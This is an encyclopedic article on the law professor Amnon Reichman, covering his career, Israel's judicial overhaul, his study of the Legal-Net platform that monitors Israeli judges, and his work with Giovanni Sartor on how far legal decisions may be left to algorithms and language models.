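# The career and work of Amnon Reichman on public law, courts and algorithms

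## Education, posts and research centres

Amnon Reichman is a professor of law at the University of Haifa in Israel. He teaches and writes on constitutional and administrative law, and on how governments use and regulate digital technology. Public lawyers have long asked who authorised an official's decision, which rules bind it and whether the people affected can challenge it. The same questions arise when a ministry or a court system uses software to assess people. Reichman has applied them to software in three co-authored works: a study of the system that monitors Israeli judges (with Yair Sagy and Shlomi Balaban), a chapter on algorithms in legal decisions (with Giovanni Sartor) and an article on the state's roles in cyberspace (with Eldar Haber).

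Public law consists of constitutional and administrative law. Constitutional law sets up the organs of the state, divides power among them and protects individual rights against them. Administrative law governs how ministries, agencies and other public bodies use the powers legislation gives them. Judicial review is a court's power to test whether a statute or an official decision is lawful. Much of its difficulty comes from discretion, the room a decision-maker has to weigh considerations when the rules do not dictate one outcome. Courts can err by reviewing discretion so closely that they make the decision themselves, or so loosely that the official goes unchecked.

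Israel has no single written constitution. The Declaration of Independence of 1948 promised one, and voters elected an assembly to write it, but the assembly decided not to, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The Knesset, Israel's single-chamber parliament, has instead passed Basic Laws that stand in for a constitution. No general law sets out how the Knesset must enact or amend them, and a governing coalition can do either with its own votes. Ronit Levine-Schnur, in *Guest Post on Israeli Supreme Court Decision Striking Down Law*, puts the average at 4.75 amendments a year between 2014 and 2022, compared with fewer than 0.15 a year in the United States since 1789. Because the government normally controls the Knesset too, a lot depends on the courts, and much of Reichman's writing is about what they should do in that position.

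### Training and appointments

Reichman earned a bachelor's degree in law (LL.B.) from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1994. In 1993–94 he also co-directed an internship programme of the Knesset and the Israel Democracy Institute, a research institute in Jerusalem. He clerked for Justice Aharon Barak of the Supreme Court in 1994–95. Barak became president of the court in 1995, and later that year, in the Mizrahi Bank case, the court asserted its power to strike down statutes that conflict with Basic Laws. After the clerkship, Reichman worked on freedom of expression, administrative law and corporate law at Abramson & Co., a Jerusalem law firm.

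Reichman earned an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1996 and an S.J.D. (a research doctorate in law) at the University of Toronto in 2000. He has since returned to Berkeley as a visitor to teach comparative constitutional law, and Cambridge University Press's website lists Berkeley as his affiliation, so it is easy to assume wrongly that his doctorate is from there too.

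After Toronto, Reichman spent a year as a fellow at Harvard's centre for ethics and the professions, and in 2001 he joined the law faculty at Haifa, according to the University of Haifa. He received tenure in 2006, according to the Minerva Center for the Rule of Law Under Extreme Conditions' *Prof. Amnon Reichman*. The University of Illinois (2018) introduced him as an associate professor when he lectured there that March, so he became a full professor later.

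At Haifa, Reichman has headed the LL.M. programme in civil and administrative law. He also wrote the syllabus for the legal part of the geography department's graduate programme in emergency and disaster management. He has taught as a visitor at Berkeley, Cardozo School of Law in New York and a judicial college in Reno, Nevada. The European University Institute, a postgraduate university in Florence, lists him in *Amnon Reichman* as a visiting fellow of its Robert Schuman Centre. His current projects there include work on regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products under adjusted rules) and on what the rise of AI models means for legal theory.

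In 2016 Reichman was president of the Israeli Law and Society Association. He has sat on the board of the Israeli Association of Public Law and belongs to the European Group of Public Law. He has received the Dusty Miller award for outstanding young scholars, a teaching prize, and competitive grants from the Israel Science Foundation and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

### Early writing on courts and rights

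Reichman's first long articles concern Canada. In *Professional Status and the Freedom to Contract* (2001), Reichman challenged a rule of Canadian common law, the law that judges build up through cases. The rule allowed a business open to the general public to refuse a customer because of race or another group characteristic. Reichman argued that it contradicted earlier cases and the structure of the common law, which rests on reasons. Reichman also argued that the rule still mattered because human rights statutes, which now deal with discrimination, had not fully displaced the common law.

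A companion article from 2002 defends *Dolphin Delivery*, the 1986 decision in which Canada's Supreme Court held that the constitutional Charter of Rights does not apply directly to private disputes governed by common law. The two positions fit together because, if the constitution binds only the state, a duty on private businesses not to discriminate must have another source, which could be the common law.

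"The Dimensions of Law", published in the *California Law Review* in 2007, is about judges. Reichman treats judging as a craft and discusses how the public perceives it and the role of the scholar who studies it. Public perception matters especially for the Israeli court, which depends on public trust more than most courts do because a coalition can easily amend the Basic Laws that define its powers.

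In "Prolonged Armed Conflict and Diminished Deference to the Military" (2010), Reichman draws on Israel's experience to argue that the court has become less willing to accept the military's judgment in place of its own during a conflict that has gone on for decades, although one would expect judges to defer to an army most during a war. He returned to the subject in 2011 with an article on judicial independence and the review of military action.

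Reichman also advised the Knesset's constitution committee, which was working on a draft constitution in 2005. He wrote short papers in Hebrew for the committee on due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state takes away a right. In *The Right to Due Process* (20 February 2005), he noted that the right primarily binds the courts, but that courts around the world had extended it to the executive and even the legislature. He wanted the draft to keep the right separate from the chapter on how the branches of government work, because a proceeding can follow all the arrangements in that chapter and still be unfair to the person in it.

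The follow-up, Reichman's paper of 13 March 2005, turned this into specific entitlements. Anyone in a judicial or administrative proceeding would be entitled to a lawyer of their choice. The state could not take away the liberty of a person who wanted adequate representation in the proceeding but did not have it, and it would pay for the lawyer if the person could not. Courts would have to decide within a reasonable time and give reasons, and there would be a right of appeal. The paper was not written with software in mind, but the rights to reasons and to appeal are two of the protections most obviously at stake when a program takes part in a decision.

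Reichman has also published articles on law and cinema, including studies of *Casablanca* and *The Third Man* written with Shulamit Almog.

### The Haifa centres

Reichman has been connected with four research bodies at Haifa, whose names are easy to confuse. His oldest connection is with the Haifa Center for Law and Technology. According to the University of Haifa, its founding director was Niva Elkin-Koren, a scholar of intellectual property and innovation policy and a former dean of the law faculty. Eldar Haber now co-directs it, according to the university's *Prof. Eldar Haber*. Reichman's part there seems to have been small. In 2004 he contributed a six-page working paper on models of judicial review for a proposed new broadcasting agency to the proceedings of a conference on that agency. The paper is an early example of his applying administrative law to the regulation of a technology.

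The Center for Cyber, Law and Policy is a separate body with a closer tie to government. Israel set up a National Cyber Bureau in 2011, and the Bureau later chose Haifa to host a research centre on law and policy for the internet, with Elkin-Koren as founding director, according to the University of Haifa's *At the Intersection of Law, National Security, Civil Liberties & Technology*. The centre's partner today is the National Cyber Directorate, which absorbed the Bureau. The centre studies cyber governance, artificial intelligence, critical infrastructure and civil rights, and has subcentres for biometrics and quantum cybersecurity, according to its *Welcome to The Center for Cyber Law & Policy*. A centre that studies civil liberties in partnership with a state security agency faces an obvious tension, and Reichman's article with Haber is about the state's conflicting roles in this field.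 Yariv's *Of Cyber And Regulation* reports that Reichman and Elkin-Koren also organised a conference at Haifa on cyber and regulation, where the speakers included Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard.

Reichman had most likely stepped down as director of the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy by March 2025, when the EUI, introducing a talk, called him its former director. *Irit Hadar*, an entry on the website of the Berlin science conference Falling Walls, lists Hadar, a Haifa professor of computer and information science, as director in 2025. The University of Haifa's faculty page lists Reichman as director, and the centre's page, *Prof. Amnon Reichman*, gives his title as academic and research director. Neither page is dated, but the newest articles on the faculty page are from 2020, so that page is probably out of date.

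The Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions, a joint German-Israeli centre, studies what happens to law in wars, disasters and other emergencies. The rule of law is the principle that power is exercised under known legal norms and can be contested. Emergencies strain it because governments then want to act fast and with few constraints. According to a web page headed *Research Areas*, the centre began in 2013 and has funding or approval to continue until 2027, and Reichman has been one of its principal investigators throughout.

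His work there has been quite practical. Reichman and colleagues, including Deborah Shmueli, a geographer and fellow investigator, published studies in 2018 and 2019 of how well Israel's regulatory system prepares the country for earthquakes. The Minerva Center for the Rule of Law Under Extreme Conditions also lists recorded talks he gave in the spring of 2020 on judicial review and the coronavirus and on Israeli emergency law.

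Reichman founded the Research Forum on the Rule of Law, which is part of the law faculty. Both Haifa and the EUI list him as its current head, which is not the case for the cyber centre.

### The judicial overhaul

In January 2023 a new Israeli government announced a plan to change the legal system. It would have given the government control over appointing judges, barred judicial review of Basic Laws and sharply limited review of ordinary statutes. It would also have weakened the attorney general and stopped courts from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. Supporters said unelected judges and legal advisers were keeping the government from carrying out the people's will. Opponents, who protested for most of the year, said the plan would leave the government without restraint.

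Reichman is among the opponents. In March 2025 he presented a paper at the EUI called *Cats, cream and constitutional capture*. According to the EUI's abstract (2025), the paper places the plan among the attempts by illiberal governments elsewhere to capture constitutional checks and balances. The title plays on a Hebrew idiom about leaving the cat to guard the cream. In the subtitle, he calls the matter an agency problem, an economics term for when someone who holds power on another's behalf uses it for their own ends. The power here is constituent power, the authority to write or amend a constitution, which in Israel the ordinary parliamentary majority holds.

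The paper centres on one part of the plan that became law. In July 2023 the Knesset amended Basic Law: The Judiciary so that no court could review the reasonableness of decisions by the cabinet or its ministers. On 1 January 2024, in *Movement for Quality Government in Israel v. The Knesset* (2024), the Supreme Court struck down the amendment by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen justices held that the court may review Basic Laws in extreme cases (Levine-Schnur counts thirteen).

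Most commentators have explained the ruling through the doctrine of the unconstitutional constitutional amendment, under which a change is invalid if its content destroys something essential to the constitutional order. Reichman thinks the ruling rests mainly on a less famous doctrine, abuse of constituent power. *The Knesset's Power to Set the "Rules of the Game"* (2025) explains that this doctrine concerns the purpose of a change, and so applies when a majority uses its power over the constitution for an improper end. Reichman argues that courts in other countries could use it, and other doctrines with the same logic, against similar attempts at capture.

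This reading of the 2024 judgment is contestable. Levine-Schnur quotes Chief Justice Esther Hayut's finding that the amendment could not be reconciled with the separation of powers and the rule of law, which sounds like an objection to its content. But the justices in the majority differed over what limits the Knesset's constituent power, so the basis of the decision can be explained in more than one way. The choice matters for a court that wants to borrow the idea, because a content test requires judges to say what the core of the constitution is, while a purpose test requires them to show the legislature's real aim, which legislators seldom admit.

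The overhaul continued after the reasonableness ruling. In 2025 the Knesset changed the committee that selects judges, replacing its professional representatives with political ones, and in 2026 it made the attorney general's opinions non-binding. A newly elected majority is now moving to repeal both laws and several others on an expedited timetable. Three of the repeal bills had passed their preliminary readings by 29 November 2026, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Repealing Legislation in the Newly Elected Knesset*.

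## How software changed the management of Israel's judges

Reichman came to court software through an older problem in public law, how to keep judges independent of the people who run the courts. In 2008 the head of Israel's court administration published a comparison of caseloads in 17 countries that Reichman had written with Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Eran Vigoda-Gadot, according to the University of Haifa. In 2010 he contributed a chapter on judicial "non-dependence" to a Canadian book on judicial independence, giving an Israeli perspective on the Provincial Judges Reference, a 1997 decision of Canada's Supreme Court about how governments may set judges' pay. The chapter's subtitle uses two terms from systems theory. "Operational closure" means that the legal system's own criteria determine what is lawful, and "cognitive openness" means that the system still takes in outside information,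 so judges can know about budgets and backlogs without basing their decisions on them.

The Israel Science Foundation then funded research on how the courts are run, through grants 860/12 and, later, 2267/16. The first grant supported *Agencification and the administration of courts in Israel* (2020), which Reichman wrote with Guy Lurie and Yair Sagy. It examines the Director of Courts, who heads the Administration of Courts. "Agencification" here means that the Director's office gained new capacities and came to think differently about using them. Lurie, Reichman and Sagy found that this had transformed the office's powers, organisation and way of working, and that the Director now regulates judges in important respects. They conclude that any proper assessment of judicial independence in Israel must consider the office. A threat to independence from the office would come from inside the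 court system, whereas lawyers tend to look for threats from ministers and parliaments.

### What Legal-Net does

Much of what the Director knows about individual judges comes from Legal-Net, the platform Reichman, Sagy and Balaban examine in *From a Panacea to a Panopticon* (2020). Both grants supported the study. Israel's magistrate and district courts handle their cases through Legal-Net, and their managers use it to monitor judges' work. It does not cover the Supreme Court, the religious courts or the bodies that enforce judgments.

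A judge who logs in to Legal-Net sees a list of her pending tasks. She writes her decisions on the platform, as instructed, and not on her own computer. Lawyers use it to file documents, pay fees and follow their cases, and each side can see whether the other has opened a file. In 2017 the platform had about 3,900 users inside the court system and 14,000 connected law offices, and lawyers filed roughly three quarters of their requests through it.

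Because nearly everything passes through the platform, it also produces statistics. Managers can see how many cases a judge has open, how long she takes to decide a certain kind of motion and how often she grants it. They can then compare judges or courts. Reichman and colleagues knew of no other court platform that combined so many functions. The US federal courts, for instance, have no central system with comparable reach.

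### From pencil ledgers to a production line

Reichman and colleagues divide the history of Legal-Net into four approaches to technology. Nobody planned this sequence, and the people involved did not necessarily think in these terms.

In the early 1990s the administration could not reliably say how many cases the courts had. Clerks kept handwritten ledgers, sometimes in pencil so they could correct them, and entered the opening and closing of cases into a mainframe computer that later began to crash regularly. Dan Arbel, a judge who became Director in 1998, recalled that in the mid-1990s there were 1.2 million cases for 400 judges, or 3,000 each.

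The first response was what Reichman and colleagues call the administrative approach, which treats technology as a neutral tool for handling a large workload. One example, the Courtrooms Management System of the late 1990s, linked courtrooms to the clerks' offices and gave the heads of the judiciary their first fairly realistic picture of each court's caseload. It also generated monthly reports on each judge's productivity. Chief Justice Barak, for whom Reichman had clerked, and the Director summoned judges with weak reports. The supposedly neutral system therefore had consequences for judges, and some of them resented it.

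Arbel wanted to go further and take the structural approach, in which software sets hard limits on what people can do. As president of the magistrate courts in Tel Aviv, he had already used a small system, nicknamed Clouds, that allocated cases and flagged delays. In July 2000 the administration invited companies to build a much larger system for the whole judiciary. The planned system would have allocated cases without letting judges override it, and could have stopped a judge from moving on to other work until she had finished her overdue work.

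This ambitious plan took shape in the late 1990s and had failed by the end of 2002. Judges objected to losing control over their cases. A pilot of a fully digital courtroom in Ramla ran for a year and a half, and the judge who worked in it found that the equipment distracted him from judging. Only one company bid for the main contract. The tenders committee rejected its bid because the price was above the administration's estimate, and the money went back to the Finance Ministry.

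The administration started again, one module at a time. Since the software companies needed precise specifications, the technical team had to ask judges and clerks what each part of the system required. This led to an attitude that Reichman and colleagues call "managerial-integrative", the view that technology is a shared platform that coordinates the parts of an organisation and gives its members a sense of belonging to one body. Their example is the consultations, which made people in different offices aware of each other's problems. There was still a hierarchy, since someone had to decide who could see whose data, but it was less obvious.

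The values-based approach dates from about November 2003. Its premise is that designers cannot avoid building values into a system and should therefore choose them openly. Barak wanted Legal-Net to reflect transparency and accountability, and Boaz Okon, a judge who soon replaced Arbel as Director, led the work to build these values into the software. For example, they planned to map the typical course of each kind of case and show it to the public as well as to court managers. Barak also had a practical motive, as he expected reliable figures to show that judges were overworked, which would help him ask for more judges and a larger budget.

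Okon's team built the system around business process management, a method companies use to break production into steps and measure each one. Okon spent hundreds of hours dividing civil procedure and the main criminal procedures into 48 standard stages, each with an expected duration. When a judge misses a deadline or leaves a case without a next step, Legal-Net issues an alert. She can ignore the alert, but the system keeps a record of it. In the original design, an alert left unresolved for a month would also appear on the screen of her supervisor, usually the president of her court. The team hid this escalation after judges opposed it. A further level, which would have let senior judges see all their subordinates' assignments, seems never to have been used.

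The launch went badly. The courts' typists went on strike because they feared mass dismissals, and the president of the pilot court had to back up the system by hand. But the administration could not keep the old system going, so after eleven weeks it went ahead with a Legal-Net that still had bugs.

### Pressure without an order

Reichman and colleagues call this constant collection of data about judges the "technological gaze". The panopticon in their title is Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard can watch every inmate and no inmate knows when the guard is looking. The comparison fits only partly, because judges can also see data about each other in Legal-Net. Detailed statistics on individuals go to the heads of the system, but every judge can see how many cases a colleague has open and what stage they have reached. Reichman and colleagues accept that this might weaken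 the hierarchy, since judges can use the figures to challenge their managers. The public can also see data about judges. In 2012 the Supreme Court sided with the newspaper *TheMarker*, which had asked for the number and age of open cases in the Supreme Court and the district courts, with the judges' names.

Comparing judges' caseloads can influence a judge even when nobody tells her what to do. Suppose she has 200 open cases and her colleagues average 150. One of hers is a complicated building dispute that needs three more days of witnesses, but in a simple count of open cases it counts the same as an uncontested debt claim. She knows that her court president and colleagues can see her total, and that the figures may matter if she asks for a sabbatical, because Barak and Okon meant them to inform such decisions. Hearing the witnesses would keep the case open for weeks, while pressing the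 parties to settle may close it by the afternoon.

The influence is hard to detect because the judge might have pressed the parties to settle anyway. Encouraging a settlement and limiting the evidence are ordinary uses of a judge's discretion, so an appeal court would probably find nothing to correct. There is also no instruction that anyone could challenge as interference. The traditional protections of judicial independence work best against orders, threats and pay cuts, none of which are present here.

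Better measurement would reduce the problem. The administration has been developing weights so that a difficult case counts for more than an easy one. It first wanted the weights for discussions about budgets and procedural reform, but by 2020 it also planned to use them to tell each judge how much work it expected from her in a given period.

Reichman and colleagues also argue that Legal-Net changed how judges understand their job, moving them from "retail justice" towards "wholesale justice", probably without anyone intending it. In retail justice, a judge gives her full attention to resolving the case in front of her. In wholesale justice, the courts provide a service to the public, and success means applying the law to a large number of cases as smoothly as possible. Barak and Okon chose the software because they wanted accountability, but it also brought production-line thinking.

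Whether this is a loss depends partly on the alternative, since waiting years for a well-reasoned judgment also serves a litigant badly. Orna Rabinovich-Einy, who wrote about the Israeli system in 2008, viewed it more favourably. She saw its capacity to learn from its own data as an advantage and thought that more efficient courts could increase access to justice. Reichman and colleagues answer that the monitoring should be weighed too.

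### How strong the evidence is

The study covers a single case and relies on documents and interviews with ten people. Most of the interviews took place between 2014 and 2016. Nine of the interviewees are named in the acknowledgements, and the tenth, Moshe Gal, is named in the notes.

| Role | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Judges, all former Directors of Courts | Dan Arbel, Boaz Okon, Yitzhak Ravivi, Moshe Gal |
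| Members of the design team | Yarden Yardeni, Haim Gonen |
| Court administrators | Shlomit Levy, Zion Caspi |
| Founder of the courts' research division | Keren Weinshall-Margel |
| Former head of the Bar Association's computing committee | Haim Ravia |

The interviewees were well placed to explain how Legal-Net came about, though several were describing their own decisions. The account of the tender, the 48 stages, the alerts and the rules on access seems solid. But Reichman and his colleagues interviewed no judge whose only connection with Legal-Net was having to use it. They inferred judges' self-conception from the software's design and from what managers and designers remembered of judges' reactions. They have no figures on whether judges pressed for more settlements or held shorter hearings after the launch, and they make the point about settlements cautiously, calling it "not inconceivable".

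Caseload may also explain the change, since a judge with 3,000 cases a year might start to think about them in bulk with or without software. Some of the study's findings also suggest that the change was incomplete. Fewer than a sixth of about 800 judges worked only with Legal-Net's electronic files, and many still printed most of their trial materials. Screens were inconvenient, but Reichman and colleagues could not rule out that some judges disliked what the technology was doing to their role. If so, the idea that judges should treat each case individually had survived.

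The best numerical support comes from the United States, where William Young, a federal judge, and Jordan Singer reported that federal judges decided far more pending motions in the two weeks before a twice-yearly reporting deadline. This is decent evidence that reports affect when judges decide, but not that they affect who wins or that Israeli judges react the same way.

Singer also reviewed the article favourably in July 2020 for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend work they like. Singer reads it as a story about organisations, in which court leaders first tried to impose a system that did not fit the courts' culture, then failed to foresee how much its successor would change that culture. Singer adds that American courts, which have relied increasingly on statistical reports for half a century, should take note. But Singer states as fact that Israeli judges felt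 pressure to resolve all their open matters quickly, and the interviews cannot fully support that claim. The study shows that Legal-Net gives managers the means to exert this pressure, and the pressure is plausible, but how often it changes what a judge does is still unknown.

### Legal-Net and AI in the courts in 2025–26

Legal-Net is still in use, and it now supplies data to other people's software. In a letter of 7 June 2026, the Administration of Courts described an interface through which lawyers' programs can retrieve information, but only from cases in which the lawyer represents a party. People and companies that sign an undertaking can also get a feed of the judgments and decisions published on Legal-Net in the previous 30 days, and commercial legal databases have done so. Reichman and colleagues warned in 2020 that court data could be used to profile how individual judges tend to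 handle cases, and that such profiles might invite manipulation. The feed does not include the managers' statistics, but the published decisions could still be used to build such profiles and to try to predict what a judge will decide.

Court leaders have been wary of using AI to judge cases. In 2023 Michael Spitzer, then the Director, was considering AI to make the courts more efficient but said it would not replace judicial discretion (JNS, *Israel mulls AI assistance for courts*). His predecessor, Yigal Marzel, had wanted "people, not machines" in courts (Israel Hayom, *Israel weighs incorporating AI into courts*, 2023).

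The rulings of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern AI that people other than judges bring into the courtroom. In a case described in rcip.co.il's *AI in the Courtroom* (2025), an insurance company gave a court-appointed expert an AI-written summary of medical records. Judge Tali Merom of the Haifa Magistrates Court opposed letting the expert have it. Courts at every level warned lawyers during 2025 about unchecked AI in their filings, and Gal Livshits, a litigator at the firm Barnea, expected them to impose higher personal penalties in 2026. In December 2026 a court ordered a lawyer to pay 5,000 shekels over invented precedents and held that an apology could reduce such a payment but not remove it, according to NEWSru.co.il's report on the ruling (2026).

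The most important of these cases for public law involves the municipality of Ramat Gan. Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *Israeli Supreme Court Punishes Municipality's Reckless Use of AI* that the city relied on AI-generated material in a dispute over services for a child with special needs. The material cited an Education Ministry directive and court rulings that did not exist. On 22 March 2026 the Supreme Court took the exceptional step of ordering the city to pay 30,000 shekels in costs. Deputy President Noam Solberg noted that the court had dealt with AI fabrications in lawyers' pleadings before, but that this time a public authority had used AI in its dealings with a citizen. The difference is important because a family can hardly contest a decision based on a rule that does not exist.

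AI is also adding to judges' work. In November 2026, a Tel Aviv judge said that more and more people without lawyers were filing AI-drafted documents with a note asking the court not to penalise them for mistakes (NEWSru.co.il, 2026). Someone has to check the citations in those documents, and a count of open cases does not measure the time that takes.

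## How much legal decision-making can be left to algorithms

In *Algorithms and Regulation*, Reichman and Sartor (2021) ask how much of a legal decision judges and officials may leave to software. A judge who lets software draft a ruling hands over part of a decision, and so does a ministry that lets software refuse a benefit. The chapter appears in *Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society*, which the two edited with four other scholars. Sartor, a legal theorist at the European University Institute, has long worked on computer models of legal reasoning. They wrote before chatbots came into general use, so some of their claims about the limits of machines now need checking.

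### Three kinds of algorithm

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions precise enough to follow without further thought. A clerk who works out a tax bill from a printed table is following an algorithm, even without a computer.

Reichman and Sartor distinguish algorithms by what the state uses them for. An application algorithm applies legal criteria that people have fixed in advance to the facts of a case, such as when a tax authority calculates a refund. A discretionary algorithm is a learning system that may itself derive the criteria for a state decision. A welfare agency might train one on past fraud investigations and find that it picks out claimants by a combination of features that no statute mentions. A policy algorithm helps the state choose or assess a regulatory scheme rather than decide a single case. A health ministry could use one to compare ways of controlling a disease.

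Discretionary algorithms cause most of the legal difficulty. Courts usually review discretion by asking whether the official considered the relevant matters, gave each a defensible weight and ignored the irrelevant ones. If a neural network has found its own criteria and stored them as millions of numbers, nobody may be able to say what those criteria were, and a court would then have little to review.

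### From legal rules to moral agents

The argument for limits starts with the nature of law. Legal systems contain rules ("do not exceed 50 km/h"), standards ("drive with reasonable care") and values (equality). Several of these can apply to the same case, often with no further rule to determine which prevails. Applying even a single rule takes judgement, because its words are unclear in borderline cases and following them literally may defeat its purpose in a case nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought officials had real choice mainly in such borderline cases, whereas his fellow philosopher Hans Kelsen thought a norm only ever sets limits within which the official must choose. Reichman and Sartor conclude that discretion is part of what makes law deserve respect, because it connects a rule's words to its purpose.

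Developers give a learning system past cases with their outcomes, and it uses the correlations it finds to predict the outcome of a new case. In medicine, the patient's later health can show whether a diagnosis was right. Nothing comparable shows whether a court read a contract correctly, so a system for legal decisions mostly has to learn by copying past decision-makers, including their biases. Reichman and Sartor borrow Leibniz's term "blind thought" to describe how such a system works, because it handles words without connecting them to the people and things they stand for.

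A government can still turn predictions into decisions. It can write a fixed rule, such as refusing every loan where the predicted chance of default exceeds 20%. It can set a goal and let the system learn how to reach it, or have the system do whatever it predicts a human would have done. In each case, someone has already made the value choice by picking the threshold, the goal or the decisions to imitate. This moves discretion to an earlier point, where the person affected is less likely to see it.

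Better machines could overturn much of this argument, but its last step is meant to hold even if machines improve. Reichman and Sartor hold that the rule of law requires moral agents to make and apply legal norms. Every legal system makes mistakes, and someone suffers from each one. On their view, a person can tolerate a human official's mistake because both have a sense of what it is like to suffer from one. A machine does not share that solidarity, so its mistakes are harder to justify to the victim even if it makes fewer of them.

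They therefore want a human in the loop (who makes or approves each decision) or over the loop (who supervises the system and can intervene). They would want this even if AI passed a "legal Turing Test", meaning that nobody could tell its work from that of a competent human decision-maker, as long as it still made some errors. The argument might not apply to a perfect machine, but their definition of error includes failing to fit the law's underlying values. People disagree about those values, so it is hard to see how anyone could establish that a machine was perfect.

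### Language models in the judge's seat

In 2021 Reichman and Sartor reported that programs for predicting judgments were not very accurate, and that some "predicted" cases using passages from the judgment itself. That has changed somewhat. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four leading language models on every case argued on the merits in the US Supreme Court's 2025–26 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, though the usual metrics overstated their performance. But a judge has to give a justified decision, and predicting what her colleagues would do is at most a small part of that.

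In a test closer to judging, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o was influenced only by precedent, as law students had been, and no change to its instructions made it behave like the judges. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described another experiment, in which the task was to determine which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake.

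Language models can apply clear rules, at least in tidy test cases, and may do it more reliably than judges, but this doesn't show whether they use discretion well. The defendant's likeability had no legal bearing on the war crimes appeal, so ignoring it was arguably what the rule of law requires, and Reichman and Sartor describe the rule of law as a protection against whim. But they also want an official to notice when applying a rule strictly would defeat its purpose. A model that always follows the rule would pass Posner and Saran's test but could still miss such cases. Distinguishing it from a model that uses discretion well would require a case in which the law itself calls for an exception.

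In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half the people gave the reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, which is some evidence against the view that machines cannot apply legal standards. However, their answers varied less, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour the government and companies, and to agree more with respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Favouring the government is especially bad in public law, where the state is usually a party. The test was limited, though, because the models had to answer with only a number, without giving reasons or considering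 the facts of a particular dispute.

Models also differ. For *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A court that installed either model would be adopting a view of what contracts are for, perhaps without realising it. Discretion would move to an earlier point, to whoever buys the software.

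The worst results come from Poland. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models averaged 72% on factual correctness and under 40% on legal reasoning in the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. Those models are more than a year old, so the scores are poor evidence of a lasting limit on what models can do.

The claim that machines cannot make legal decisions therefore looks wrong for clear rules and doubtful for everyday standards. These experiments hardly test it on unforeseen exceptions, where Reichman and Sartor's argument is strongest. A defender could reply that a model may give good answers without understanding anything, but even then the objection has to be about legitimacy.

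### Is a human still needed?

Human judges do not set a very high standard for algorithms to meet. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites an experiment in which the numbers on rigged dice changed the sentences people chose for identical facts. The language models tested in the paper were less prone than people to a halo effect, in which prestige influences the rest of a judgement, but more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, in which someone who has been wronged is judged to have a better character.

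Reichman and Sartor grant that machines may make fewer errors, but answer that the remaining errors are harder to justify. This argument is hard to accept without some limit. Suppose a system would wrongly jail 5 people in every 1,000 and judges would wrongly jail 15. Keeping the judges would put ten more people in every 1,000 in prison, and the judges' capacity for empathy would probably be little comfort to them. Reichman and Sartor do not say how large the gap would have to be before it outweighed the value of a human decision. They treat the choice between biased data and biased people as a policy question, and count society's ability to recognise and remedy past wrongs as a point in favour of human decision-makers.

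Their account of why people tolerate mistakes is also partly a claim about psychology, but they cite no studies of how people react. People may care more about other things, such as speed or fair procedure. The legal commentator David Lat was due in traffic court over a ticket when he wrote *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, and he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" instead. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed residents of Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), found that their view of legal authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure had been fair. If people want a proper hearing, a machine with enough time for each case might satisfy them better than a judge with forty cases that morning.

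Reichman and Sartor could reply that their concern is what the state owes people, regardless of what people would accept. Elsewhere in the chapter they say that human dignity entitles a person to a decision by another moral agent. This is probably the better defence, but it makes the argument about shared suffering less important, and it will not persuade anyone who doesn't already see dignity that way.

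The most damaging objection to an argument about moral agency is that the human meant to act as a safeguard may simply approve what the machine produces, so that nobody exercises any judgement. Reichman and Sartor see this danger and want officials trained to recognise how scores and profiles can sway them. They also want more human involvement where a decision calls for empathy, value judgements or handling exceptions. They don't explain how anyone would check that officials had actually exercised judgement.

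This has become a practical problem. Jaitley, Linna et al. (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges. Only 112 replied, but most of those use AI at least occasionally. Akdemir, Lim et al. (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, describe a form of judging in which a language model contributes to the opinion but the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. Keeping control takes careful reading, and the judges who marked the Polish exam warned that an AI answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Legal-Net lets managers see a judge's backlog, which gives her a reason to read quickly.

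Suing the judge is not much of a remedy either. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a US federal court upheld judicial immunity in such a case. The immunity protects judges' independence, but it leaves appeal as the main way to catch rulings that no human really made.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Before language models, American courts faced a version of this problem with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In the Loomis case, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2016, a man challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS assessment. He argued that he could not contest the score because the company kept its method secret, and that the program might be racially biased. The court found no violation of due process, since the judge remained free to decide how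 much weight to give the score. It added that judges should be warned of doubts about the program's racial fairness.

The court was relying on the judge as the human in the loop, but she could not see the company's method either, so it is unclear how she was supposed to work out the right weight.

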